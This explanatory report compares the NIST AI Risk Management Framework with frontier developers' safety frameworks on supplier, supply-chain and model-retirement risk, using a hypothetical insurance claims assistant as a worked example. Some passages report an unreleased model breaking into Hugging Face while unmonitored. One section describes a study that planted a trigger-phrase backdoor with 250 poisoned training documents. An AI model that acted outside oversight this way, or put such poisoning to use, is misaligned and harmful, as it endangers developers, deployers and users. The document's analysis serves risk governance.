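# Third-party, supply-chain and decommissioning risk in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and in frontier AI safety frameworks

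## What are the two kinds of framework, and how can they be compared?

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to managing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. A frontier framework is a policy in which an AI developer describes how it will test its own most capable models for severe dangers and what it will do if it finds them.

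Critics find that frontier frameworks, compared with the AI RMF, omit the risks a developer takes on from its suppliers, the risks it passes to companies that build on its models, and the risks of taking a model out of service. Whether this criticism is fair depends partly on what each document is for.

### The AI RMF

In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop the AI Risk Management Framework. In its roadmap, NIST says the framework is not specific to any sector or use and is meant for organisations of all sizes that design, develop, deploy or use AI. It is therefore meant for both a hospital that buys a program for reading X-rays and the company that trained the program.

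The working part of the framework is a list of outcomes, which NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups under four headings called functions. Under Govern, the hospital decides who answers for AI risks, which policies apply and how much risk it will accept. Under Map, it writes down what the program is for, whom it could harm and which components come from outside, and then makes a first decision on whether to go ahead. Under Measure, it tests the program before use and regularly afterwards. Under Manage, it ranks the risks it has found, acts on them, and prepares to respond to incidents or switch the program off.

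The functions are divided into categories, and the categories into 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome that an organisation should achieve. Nineteen subcategories fall under Govern, and three of those directly concern suppliers or decommissioning. Govern 6.1 covers policies for third-party risks, Govern 6.2 covers contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party data or systems, and Govern 1.7 covers phasing out AI systems safely. A few subcategories under Map and Manage also cover these topics.

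NIST warns that the actions are not a checklist and lets organisations choose among the subcategories. It expects most organisations to start with Govern and move on to Map, but does not require any order. The subcategories are loosely worded. A typical one begins "Processes and procedures are in place" without specifying what the processes are. The Playbook, an online companion that is also voluntary, suggests concrete actions for each subcategory. For more specialised guidance, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page lists a profile for generative AI, released in July 2024, and an April 2026 concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure such as power and water.

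NIST is revising version 1.0. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes in the online edition of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). A year later, NIST's pages still described the revised version as in progress, and no draft appears to be public as of early October 2026. NIST still lists the framework by name on its AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last changed on September 30, 2026.

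The instructions in the Action Plan apply most obviously to Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and perhaps to a subcategory of Measure on environmental impact. Govern 1.7 and Govern 6 contain none of the words the White House objected to. NIST could still rewrite or renumber them while revising the document, so this report cites them as they appear in version 1.0.

### Frontier frameworks

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and describes it as its voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks from AI systems (Anthropic, 2026). Frontier frameworks differ in their details, but most share a basic mechanism. The developer defines a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to give real help to someone making a biological weapon. It then runs evaluations to test whether a model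 has reached that level. If the model has, or if the developer cannot rule it out, the developer must add stronger safeguards, such as refusal training, input and output filters, monitoring, and limits on access. It must also better protect the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because a thief who copies them gets the model without the filters and monitoring around it.

In February 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's thresholds was AI R&D-4, the ability to automate entry-level AI research. If a model crossed it, the company had to make the case that it had identified and mitigated the risks of that model pursuing its own goals. On its page of RSP updates, Anthropic (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked, so it published a report on the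 risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

Everything in that sequence depends on what the model can do. The sequence has no natural place for a poisoned dataset, a cloud host that fails, or a deployer whose product stops working because a model has gone offline. A developer can add such risks, but the sequence does not itself lead to them, whereas the AI RMF lists them as numbered items.

Seven developers matter most for the comparison.

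| Developer | Frontier framework | Version or date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 18, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | First published May 2024 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | First published February 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | First published February 2025 |
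| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | First published February 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | First published, as a draft, February 2025 |

The dates for the last five companies are those of first publication. These documents change quickly, so newer texts may now be in force. Counting *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. NIST has issued one version of the AI RMF over a longer period.

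Some of the revisions are substantial. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, was a comprehensive rewrite around two new kinds of publication: Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the combined risk from all its deployed models. Version 3.3, three months later, revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A general judgment of "the RSP" from 2025 may therefore not apply to later versions.

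On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). By that account, most of the text dates to December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building. Any judgement based on the existing text may therefore soon need redoing. OpenAI decided on the rewrite because it had concluded that its Astra model might have reached the framework's critical threshold for cyber capability, and because an unreleased OpenAI model, during testing, had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's models and datasets. OpenAI was not monitoring that model at the time because it had underestimated what the model could do.

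Anthropic also maintains a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, alongside the RSP to meet California's disclosure law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that this framework is a weaker alternative to the RSP, with no binding provisions on Anthropic's internal use of its own models. Calvin also objects that version 3 of the RSP dropped an earlier promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if Anthropic could not give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not oblige it to do so. Both objections are Calvin's characterisations, made during a dispute over a draft bill. Because Anthropic has two documents, a comparison with NIST has to track which one contains each promise.

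### Who depends on whom

A developer of frontier models uses several kinds of supplier. Publishers and data vendors supply text and images, volunteers and companies supply software libraries, and chip makers and data-centre owners supply computing power. Contractors write and grade example answers, and outside testers probe the finished model. The developer turns what suppliers provide into a set of weights, which a cloud host runs on its servers. The host may be the developer itself or another company.

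The deployer is downstream of the developer. For example, a bank might offer its customers an assistant that sends their questions to the model. A fine-tuner between the two may train the model further on the bank's own records, which changes how the model behaves. The customers may not know whose model is answering them.

The developer is in the middle of this chain. It is the third party when the bank applies Govern 6, but when it applies Govern 6 itself, the third parties are its data vendors, testers and cloud host. A framework can cover one of these relationships thoroughly and the other not at all, so a critic who says that frontier frameworks neglect "third-party risk" needs to specify which relationship they mean. The underlying difficulty, according to NIST, is that the people in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot fully see or control the other parts, and good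 intentions at one stage can be undermined at a later one.

How much a developer can do about companies further down the supply chain depends on what it has handed over. If the bank uses a hosted service, the weights stay on servers that the developer or its cloud host controls. In October 2024, Anthropic described four layers planned for its stronger safeguards: rules on who gets which kind of access, classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of past traffic, and rapid repair when someone finds a way around the protections. All four depend on traffic running through machines where the developer can install a filter or cut off a customer.

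The developer lacks that control over an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The bank runs its own copy, which the developer can neither monitor nor withdraw. Refusal training is stored in the weights, but anyone who has them can remove it with further training. Other arrangements fall between these two. A developer may let customers fine-tune a model on its servers without giving them the weights, or a cloud company may hold the weights under contract while its customers only send requests.

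### Taking a model out of service

People use several words loosely for the end of a model's life. Retirement means withdrawing a model from service. A developer that switches off access to an old model but keeps the weights has retired the model and could bring it back.

Decommissioning is the planned process for managing such a withdrawal. The developer has to find out which products still use the model, warn their owners, help them move to something else, and decide what happens to logs, test records, access keys and fine-tuned variants. A developer can retire a model without properly decommissioning it, by turning it off without warning the deployers.

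Weight deletion is the destruction of every copy of the weights under the developer's control. It does not affect copies that a thief has taken or that the public has downloaded, so a developer can retire an open-weight model from its own service and delete its own files while the model keeps running elsewhere. Decommissioning does not have to end with deletion, because a developer may have reasons to keep the weights permanently.

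### A scale for the comparison

It is rarely enough to ask whether a frontier framework "covers" suppliers or retirement, since a passing mention and a dated obligation would both get a yes. Four ratings separate the cases better:

- **Specific commitment.** The developer undertakes in its frontier framework to do an identifiable thing, so that an outsider with access to the facts could tell whether it had done it. A promise to notify deployers sixty days before withdrawing a model would qualify.
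- **General statement.** The framework contains a mention of the matter, or an intention to deal with it, but nothing that anyone could check.
- **Coverage only in another company document.** The framework has nothing, but the developer addresses the matter in a security page, a contract, a deprecation notice or a compliance filing.
- **Silence.** Neither the framework nor any other public document of the company touches on it.

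The scale is somewhat harsh on frontier frameworks, and would be just as harsh on NIST's. A developer that copied Govern 1.7 word for word into its policy would receive only a "general statement" rating for it, because NIST describes the desired result and leaves the means to the reader. The comparison therefore tests whether developers have specified how they will achieve a broad outcome, which the AI RMF does not do by itself.

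Anthropic's safeguard plans from October 2024 show why the third rating is needed. The plans include scanning all third-party software dependencies, keeping an inventory of every software component used in development and deployment, and buying staff computers directly from vetted manufacturers. These measures are the kind of supply-chain risk management NIST has in mind. But Anthropic listed them on a web page alongside its policy and called the descriptions non-binding, so judged by that page alone, they would count as coverage in another company document. Anything that appears in the Frontier Compliance Framework but not in the RSP would get the same rating.

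None of the ratings measures what a company does. On the same page, Anthropic noted that many of the security measures were already in place, whatever the status of the text describing them. A developer might well vet its suppliers carefully without publishing anything about it, so a framework's omission of a topic is only weak evidence about the company's practice. A specific commitment doesn't guarantee performance either. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP, it found a few places where it hadn't followed its own rules to the letter, including a round of evaluations that it finished three days after the three-month deadline. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Outsiders can make sense of such an admission only because the original policy set a specific deadline.

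## What does the AI RMF ask about third-party software, data and models?

A company that builds on another company's model has to manage risks in something it did not make and often cannot inspect. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* lists this problem first among the things that make AI risk hard to measure. The developer may measure risk differently from the company that uses the model, and may not disclose its method. NIST says every party should still manage the risk in whatever it develops, deploys or uses.

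NIST divides that work among six subcategories. They are Govern 6.1 and 6.2; Map 4.1 and 4.2, which cover the risks and controls for each component; and Manage 3.1 and 3.2, which cover monitoring. For systems that produce text, images and other content, the Generative AI Profile (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*) adds actions to those in the Playbook.

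In the profile, NIST explains why generative AI makes supply-chain problems worse. The training data may be too large for people to check. Training a new model is so difficult that many companies build the same few models into a wide range of products. When one of these products goes wrong, it can be hard to tell which component caused the problem.

An imaginary company shows how the subcategories work in practice. It has forty employees and sells software to insurers. It is building a claims assistant that reads a claim, summarises it, and suggests to a human adjuster whether the policy covers the loss. The assistant has three outside components:

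- A frontier model writes the summaries and suggestions. The model's developer runs it on its own servers, and the company pays for each request.
- A data broker sold the company 200,000 past claims with their outcomes. The assistant searches these for similar cases and passes them to the model, and the company keeps 300 of them aside for testing.
- An open-source library, which volunteers maintain, turns insurers' forms and emails into plain text.

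NIST prescribes no format for the records that follow, so the company's versions are only one way of doing it.

### Policies and contracts

Under Govern 6.1, an organisation has policies for AI risks from third parties, including the risk of infringing someone's intellectual property or other rights. NIST's *Govern*, the Playbook page for this function, suggests policies on thorough testing and on clear, complete instructions for use. It also suggests policies on what the organisation should know about a third-party system, namely its training data, the algorithms that trained it and that produce its answers, and its assumptions and limits. NIST adds that organisations can govern outside components as they would their own, including free software and public data. The volunteers' library therefore needs approval too, even though the company has no contract with them and pays them nothing.

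The company's record for Govern 6.1 is a written policy that no team may add an outside model, dataset or library to the product without approval from a named manager. The manager first reads the supplier's documentation and the results of tests on the company's own claims. A lawyer checks that the broker had the right to sell the past claims and that the model developer's terms allow the company to resell the model's output.

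A policy like this only works if suppliers cooperate, and several of the ten actions that NIST lists under Govern 6.1 in the Generative AI Profile aim to secure this. NIST suggests using contracts and service level agreements (contracts that set a measurable standard of service, such as hours of availability) to settle content ownership, usage rights, quality and security. It also suggests clauses that let the buyer evaluate the supplier's processes and standards. Before buying, the organisation would check each supplier against public databases of AI incidents and software vulnerabilities, and look for generative AI hidden inside other products it buys.

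Another of the ten actions is to keep an inventory of every outside party with access to the organisation's content, and a list of approved suppliers. This may be the most useful action for the claims company, because claim files contain medical reports and bank details, which the assistant could send to the model developer with every request. Four of the ten actions mention content provenance, meaning records of where a piece of content came from and who altered it. These matter less to the company, which would need such records mainly if it began to accept photographs of damage.

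The company can test how well the model summarises claims, but it cannot judge for itself whether a summary might reproduce someone's copyrighted wording, because it cannot find out which texts the developer trained the model on. The developer might promise to pay the legal costs if that happened, but the company still wouldn't know how likely a lawsuit was.

### Contingency plans

Govern 6.2 covers contingency processes for failures or incidents in "third-party data or AI systems deemed to be high-risk". In the Playbook, NIST suggests only that organisations consider backups for vital third-party AI systems and check that their incident response plans cover third-party AI.

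The Generative AI Profile has seven actions under the same subcategory, and they come much closer to a working plan. NIST suggests that an organisation:

- work out where it relies too heavily on third-party data, and identify fallbacks
- name who is responsible for responding to an incident, rehearse the response regularly, and improve the plan afterwards
- test the fallback itself, which may be people doing the work by hand
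- review contracts for terms that would let a supplier end a critical service arbitrarily
- ask suppliers to report serious incidents and to commit to response times

The claims company writes a two-page plan. If the model is unavailable for more than an hour, engineers switch the assistant to a model from a different developer, which they have already tested on the 300 claims. If that also fails, the assistant shows adjusters the original documents and they read the claims themselves. The company rehearses the switch twice a year and keeps a log of what went wrong.

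An outage is easier to handle than an error in the dataset, which could go unnoticed. If the broker admits that it recorded thousands of outcomes wrongly, the company has to know which suggestions relied on those claims and whom to tell. The plan therefore also includes a way to remove a batch of claims from the search and a list of the insurers who used the assistant while the batch was searchable.

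The profile also includes policies on redundancy for data, model weights and other system artefacts. The company can keep copies of the dataset and the library, but it can't copy the weights of a hosted model. Its only backup is another developer's model, which will answer some claims differently. Unless the two developers disclose it, the company also can't tell whether both models run on the same cloud host and would go down together.

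### A record for every component

Map 4.1 covers approaches for mapping the technical and legal risks of an AI system's components, including third-party data and software. NIST notes in the Playbook that a supplier's priorities and risk tolerance may differ from those of the organisation using its product. It gives the example of pre-trained models, which tend to rely on large, uncurated datasets, often of undisclosed origin. This raises concerns about privacy, bias and scientific validity.

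The AI RMF suggests that an organisation review audit reports, test results, product roadmaps, warranties, licences and contracts. The organisation also looks at how a supplier releases and patches its software, since irregularities there may be a source of risk. It then inventories all the third-party material the system needs, from hardware to foundation models, and considers whether it would have enough support if it lost a supplier or a key person.

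For the claims assistant, the inventory might look like this:

| Component | What the company can record by itself | What it needs the supplier to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted frontier model | Name and version, terms of service, published test results, score on the 300 claims | Sources of the training data, whether that data included the published tests, what the developer's filters block |
| Purchased claims | Years, regions and types of claim, missing fields, duplicates | How the broker obtained the claims, who recorded the outcomes, how they handled disputed cases |
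| Open-source library | Version, licence, other packages it relies on, known vulnerabilities | Whether the volunteers intend to keep maintaining it |

The developer's published test results may not be enough to fill the top row. In the profile, NIST warns that the datasets people commonly use to test models can contain wrong labels, which can distort the scores buyers use to choose a model. NIST also suggests re-evaluating risks when an organisation adapts a model to a new domain. The developer may never have tested its model on insurance claims, and the company's own results will be out of date if it later extends the assistant from car insurance to health insurance.

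Map 4.2 covers identifying and documenting internal controls for those components. NIST suggests applying ordinary procurement, security and privacy controls to everything the organisation acquires, and reviewing outside data and models for bias, privacy problems and security flaws. It also suggests giving staff documentation templates and a list of approved software. The company adds a column of controls to its inventory. For the model, software removes names and bank details before a claim leaves the company. For the dataset, an analyst checks whether insurers refused claims from some postcodes more often than similar claims from others. For the library, engineers test each update before installing it.

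Under Map 4.2, NIST suggests tracking third parties that prevent or hamper risk-mapping "as indications of increased risk", which applies directly to the right-hand column of the table. If the model developer declines to describe its training data, the company records the refusal and raises its risk rating for the model. It might then require an adjuster to approve every suggestion the model makes, instead of letting small claims through automatically as planned.

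This is a sensible way to act on missing information, but it works best when suppliers differ in how much they disclose. If every developer with a good enough model declines to answer, the company will give them all the same higher rating, which won't help it choose between them.

### Monitoring after launch

Under Manage 3.1, organisations regularly monitor the risks and benefits of third-party resources, apply controls and document them. In the Playbook, NIST suggests that organisations judge third-party systems by their own risk tolerance, starting with physical safety, legal liability, regulatory compliance, and harm to people and communities. It lists inconsistent release schedules, sparse documentation and updates incompatible with earlier versions as warning signs. It also suggests giving suppliers a way to report weaknesses in the resources they supply, and designing tests that provide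 transparency without exposing suppliers' proprietary algorithms. NIST suggests that organisations stop using third-party systems that exceed their risk tolerance.

The company keeps a monthly log with a line for each component. In March, for example, the volunteers release two library updates in a week without explaining the second. An engineer notes this, keeps the old version running and writes to the volunteers. In April the broker sends a corrected batch of claims, and the log shows who loaded it and when.

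The Generative AI Profile extends this monitoring to attacks through the supply chain. myctrl.tools' *Manage 3*, an unofficial listing of the profile's actions, lists testing for malware and for data poisoning, in which someone tampers with a dataset to change how a model behaves. It also lists reassessing a model's risks after an organisation adds retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The claims assistant uses past claims in this way, so the company has to test the model and the dataset together. A model that performs well by itself could still copy a bad decision from an old claim.

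Manage 3.2 is narrower and covers the pre-trained models that an organisation uses in development. NIST is mainly concerned with organisations that adapt an existing model to a different task because they lack the resources to build their own. It suggests listing these models in the organisation's inventory of AI systems and monitoring them, along with the components connected to them, continually and independently.

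The claims company monitors the assistant independently, without relying on the developer's announcements. Every week it runs the 300 claims through the assistant and records the model version and the number of wrong suggestions. It decides in advance to turn the suggestions off if more than 20 are wrong. For months the number stays around 12, and then one week it is 30.

The company can investigate its own side by reinstalling last month's library, restoring last month's dataset and running the test again. If the assistant still gets 30 wrong, the cause is probably in the model. But the company cannot see whether the developer changed the weights, a filter, or the standing instructions that accompany each request. NIST notes in the Playbook that a lack of documentation hinders the search for root causes.

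The company also has fewer remedies than NIST lists. In the profile, NIST suggests that organisations decommission or retrain pre-trained models that perform outside defined limits. The company can't retrain a model on someone else's servers unless the developer offers that service. It can report the problem and wait, switch to its backup, or stop offering suggestions. Govern 1.7 and Manage 2.4 cover how to stop safely.

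### What the provisions leave open

The company now has a policy, a contingency plan, an inventory with controls, a monthly log and a weekly test, but it had to choose every number in them itself. NIST doesn't define how often counts as "regularly monitored", how soon a fallback should be running, or how many errors are too many. A company that ran its 300-claim test once a year could say it met Manage 3.2 just as well as one that ran it every night.

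NIST deliberately left these choices open. It states that the AI RMF does not prescribe how much risk an organisation may accept, and that using the framework will not by itself create the right incentives. The one limit is that when a system presents unacceptable risk, for instance because severe harm is already occurring, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently. But the organisation largely decides what is unacceptable, and NIST does not enforce that decision.

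A more specific weakness is that Govern 6.2 covers only third-party data and AI systems "deemed to be high-risk", and the organisation decides which ones qualify. The suggested actions don't make the boundary clearer, since NIST recommends backups for "vital" systems under Govern 6.2 and contingency processes for "mission-critical" ones under Manage 3.1. A component can be vital without being obviously high-risk. If the open-source library that extracts text from forms stops working, no claims reach the assistant, yet few people would call the library a high-risk AI system. Read literally, Govern 6.2 doesn't cover the library, which is neither data nor an AI system, although the heading of Govern 6 refers to third-party software.

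Some limit is reasonable, because the library probably relies on dozens of other packages and a company of forty people can't keep a replacement ready for each. NIST also warns that trying to eliminate all risk can waste scarce resources. But the limit would work better if it also depended on how much the organisation relies on the component. Map 4.1 and Manage 3.1 reduce the damage somewhat, because they apply whether or not a component is high-risk. The library will at least be in the inventory and the log, where somebody may notice that it has no backup.

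A small buyer's lack of bargaining power is harder to fix. The profile's actions on contracts assume that the buyer can negotiate. A large bank might get a clause that lets it evaluate the developer's processes, but a company of forty people will more likely accept the standard terms or go elsewhere. This is an inference from the size of the two parties. But NIST also mentions documents in the profile that a supplier can prepare once and give to many customers, such as auditors' reports on its controls and software bills of materials, which list a piece of software's components. If large customers have already obtained these, a small one may get them just by asking. Neither would necessarily explain what was in the training data or why the assistant's errors went from 12 to 30.

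Defenders of the AI RMF's loose wording usually say that it lets organisations of every size use the framework. In the Playbook, NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as apply to them. A fixed rule would be hard to write. If NIST required a fallback within an hour, a large bank might comply easily, a small software company might have to give up its product, and a firm that uses AI to draft birthday cards wouldn't need the fallback at all. Some industries also have their own rules. NIST tells organisations to follow existing regulations and guidelines on acceptable risk, and to define a reasonable tolerance themselves where none exist. An insurer's regulator, for example, is better placed than NIST to decide how many wrong suggestions about claims are acceptable.

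This answers the complaint about missing numbers well, but an organisation that can choose its subcategories can also leave out the ones on third parties. IAPP's *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains*, an article from a professional association for privacy and AI governance staff, describes vendor and third-party risk as a common blind spot in AI governance programmes. That is a trade publication's impression, not a survey result, but it is what one would expect if organisations start with the systems they build themselves.

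Flexibility also doesn't solve the problem of disclosure, because the claims company can scale its own records up or down but can't fill in the right-hand column of its inventory without its suppliers. The AI RMF addresses the supplier's side in Manage 1.4, under which an organisation documents the unmitigated risks to end users and to those who acquire its systems. A model developer that followed Manage 1.4 and shared the result would give the claims company much of the information it lacks. But the developer is as free to skip that subcategory as the company is to skip Map 4.1, and Manage 1.4 covers documenting the risks, not giving the document to customers.

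## Do frontier frameworks cover the developer's own suppliers and partners?

The current frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind touch on all four main kinds of supplier (software and hardware makers, data providers, cloud hosts and outside evaluators), but mostly in general terms. Each company published a new framework or a new version between April and July 2026, so these texts are a fair test of the claim that frontier frameworks neglect suppliers, though they don't settle it for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or xAI.

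OpenAI has two relevant documents, the Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The newer one, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. When OpenAI (2026) published it in May, the company said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer text therefore counts as another company document on the four-point scale, as Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework does.

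| Supplier | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and hardware | General statement | General statement at most | General statement |
| Training data and data labour | General statement | Another company document | General statement |
| Cloud hosts | General statement | Another company document | General statement, about Google's own infrastructure |
| Outside evaluators | Specific commitment | General statement | General statement |

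None of these ratings is based on a developer's plan for handling a supplier's failure, which is the subject of Govern 6.2.

### Software, hardware and cloud hosts

Anthropic used to promise more about its suppliers than it does now. Before the rewrite of February 2026, its policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for every model, and ASL-3 applied to models that had, or might have, reached certain capability thresholds. The ASL-2 security standard in version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) included security reviews of vendors and suppliers. ASL-3 added "lifecycle security", which meant securing the chain of systems and software used to develop models, to keep out compromised components. Anthropic expected this to include a software inventory, integrity checks on software files, and controls on hardware purchases.

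Version 2.2 also had a clause on partners' environments in both the deployment standard and the security standard for ASL-3. Anthropic had to document how its models would meet the other requirements even on the systems of a partner with different safeguards. For example, if a cloud company stored a copy of the weights in its own data centre, Anthropic had to explain in writing how that copy would meet the same standard as the others. This was a specific commitment because an auditor could have asked to see the document.

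The ASL-3 security standard covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. However, it deliberately excluded states that targeted Anthropic specifically, for instance with a novel chain of attacks. An intelligence agency that tampered with servers being shipped to Anthropic would probably have been out of scope.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer contains the lifecycle clause or the clause on partners' environments. It still mentions centralised controls on third-party applications and software updates, but as an example in its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally, although it expects to meet the ones in the part of the list that includes this example. It does commit to keeping protections at least as strong as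 its existing ASL-3 ones, but doesn't list the security controls involved.

One duty that bears on cloud hosts remains in the policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, reviews major contracts for consistency with it. In version 2.2, "major contracts" meant deployment partnerships, but version 3.4 gives these only as an example, so a contract with a data vendor could now count.

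Anthropic explains that it stopped specifying controls for future models because it found such lists overly rigid. It now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue, such as that a small group could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the weights. This is reasonable, since a list can go out of date while everyone still complies with it, and a convincing argument that the weights are safe from theft would have to cover the company that stores them. But it is much harder for an outsider to notice that a supplier is missing from an argument than that an item is missing from a list, especially when the developer both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough.

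The Risk Reports that Anthropic now publishes every three to six months partly fix this. If Anthropic describes a safeguard in one of them, it must either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes, so a paragraph about inspections of a cloud host would have some of the force of a commitment. But Anthropic may redact sensitive details about organisations it works with, including where its contracts with them require this, though since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists.

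The non-binding plans from October 2024 still cover suppliers in more detail than version 3.4 does. Besides scanning its software dependencies, Anthropic planned to audit its cloud environments regularly and to have outside experts simulate attacks, including a compromise of its software supply chain.

OpenAI names the AI RMF among the standards that inform its Frontier Governance Framework, but the framework has no clause on vendors or the supply chain. OpenAI says that access controls and inspections protect the physical infrastructure that hosts its models. It doesn't say who carries out the inspections when another company owns the building. OpenAI also says it is certified under ISO 27001, an international information security standard. This certification covers suppliers indirectly, because the standard includes controls on supplier relationships, but the framework doesn't mention those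 controls or identify which suppliers OpenAI has checked.

An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes safeguards and controls for models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI calls these illustrative and says the safeguards are not a definitive list of what it will apply to a given launch. Any supplier control in the appendix is therefore an example of what OpenAI might do, which is why the table includes the words "at most". The rewrite of the framework is an obvious opportunity to make a firmer promise. The changes reported in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) include stronger monitoring during development and earlier security safeguards, both of which concern OpenAI's own models.

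Google is in a different position because it runs its own data centres. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, relies on Google's common security infrastructure and its Secure AI Framework, which covers everything from data and infrastructure to applications. It grades the protection of model weights using levels from RAND, a US research institute, but adopts only RAND's goals for each level, not the concrete measures in RAND's report. An outsider can therefore tell which kinds of attacker Google means to stop, but not whether it checks the firmware on the servers it buys.

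### A breach at an ordinary vendor

In November 2025, OpenAI announced that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a company whose software tracked how people used OpenAI's developer platform website. According to OpenAI's notice, the attacker exported data that included some customers' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no chats, passwords, payment details or access keys. Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on November 9 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on November 25, and OpenAI published its notice the next day. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began notifying the affected customers, and said it would review the security of its other vendors.

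Frontier frameworks leave out this kind of incident, and the omission is easy to defend here because the attacker did not come close to reaching the weights and no capability threshold was relevant. A policy on biological weapons doesn't need to cover website analytics. The omission is harder to defend if an attacker uses a minor vendor to reach something more important. For example, an attacker with a list of developers' names and email addresses could send them convincing messages to steal their passwords.

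Govern 6.2 would not strictly have applied either, because analytics software is neither third-party data nor an AI system. But NIST suggests a contract term on incident reporting in its Generative AI Profile, and such a term might have shortened the 16 days OpenAI waited to find out whose details the attacker had taken.

### Poisoned training data

Tampered training data can pass through several organisations without any of them noticing. Suppose somebody publishes a few hundred web pages in which an unusual phrase always comes before the same kind of misleading text. A crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, copies them along with billions of others. A data vendor buys the collection, removes duplicates and obvious spam, and sells the rest to a developer. The developer combines it with text from other sources and trains a model on the mixture.

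By this stage the model may have learned to respond to the phrase as the attacker wanted. Deleting the pages from the dataset doesn't change the weights, so the developer would have to retrain the model, or train it further and hope that the behaviour disappears. A company that builds a product on the model also gets the hidden behaviour, even though it never had a copy of the pages.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *A small number of samples can poison LLMs of any size*, which tested how many documents such an attack would need. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random words.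 The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

With 100 poisoned documents the attack was unreliable, but 250 were enough at every model size. The researchers had given larger models more text, so the largest trained on more than twenty times as much as the smallest, yet it needed about the same number of poisoned documents. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text. In this experiment, then, the attack did not get harder as datasets grew, as it would have if the attacker had needed to control a fixed share of the data.

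The result has limits that the title doesn't mention. Frontier models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and the researchers said it was unclear whether the pattern would continue. They also chose a harmless behaviour that is easy to learn and measure. An attacker would gain little from a model that occasionally produces nonsense, and would more likely want it to write insecure code or ignore its refusal training. The researchers noted that such attacks may be harder. The attacker must also get the documents past the developer's filters, and later training may weaken what the model learned from them.

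Still, if a few hundred documents can be enough, nobody will find them by reading samples from a collection of billions. A developer needs to know where each batch of data came from and which models it trained on that batch. The data vendor may have the only record of where the data came from.

Google DeepMind comes closest to addressing this in its framework. Its "Security Level 2+", which it recommends for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities, may include reviewing training data for signs of tampering. But a developer mostly learns what a model can do by testing it after training, when any poisoned documents have already had their effect. Google DeepMind could avoid this problem by checking the data for every large model in advance. It says that it applies some mitigations before a model reaches a threshold, but it doesn't promise to review training data that early.

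OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentions filtering training data, but to keep a model from learning dangerous knowledge. Its Frontier Governance Framework says the company's security programme protects training data from compromise. This seems to mean data that OpenAI already has, and a dataset could have been poisoned before OpenAI bought it. OpenAI also says it screens and trains contractors, but doesn't say whether this includes people who label data for an outside company.

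Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development activities and use AI to search them for problems, including training data that conflicts with the published principles that shape its models. This search might catch a document that openly teaches a model to deceive people, but it would be less likely to catch one whose meaning depends on an obscure trigger. Anthropic also recommends that developers of the most capable models make a strong argument that nobody has trained dangerous goals into those models, deliberately or inadvertently. The argument would have to cover poisoning by a supplier, although Anthropic doesn't mention suppliers here.

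Govern 6.2 fits poisoned data better than an analytics breach because it explicitly covers third-party data. A developer would need much the same plan as the insurance software company had for its purchased claims, but the developer would have to trace a bad batch to whole models and decide in advance who could withdraw a model. None of the three companies describes such a plan in the texts compared here.

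### Outside evaluators
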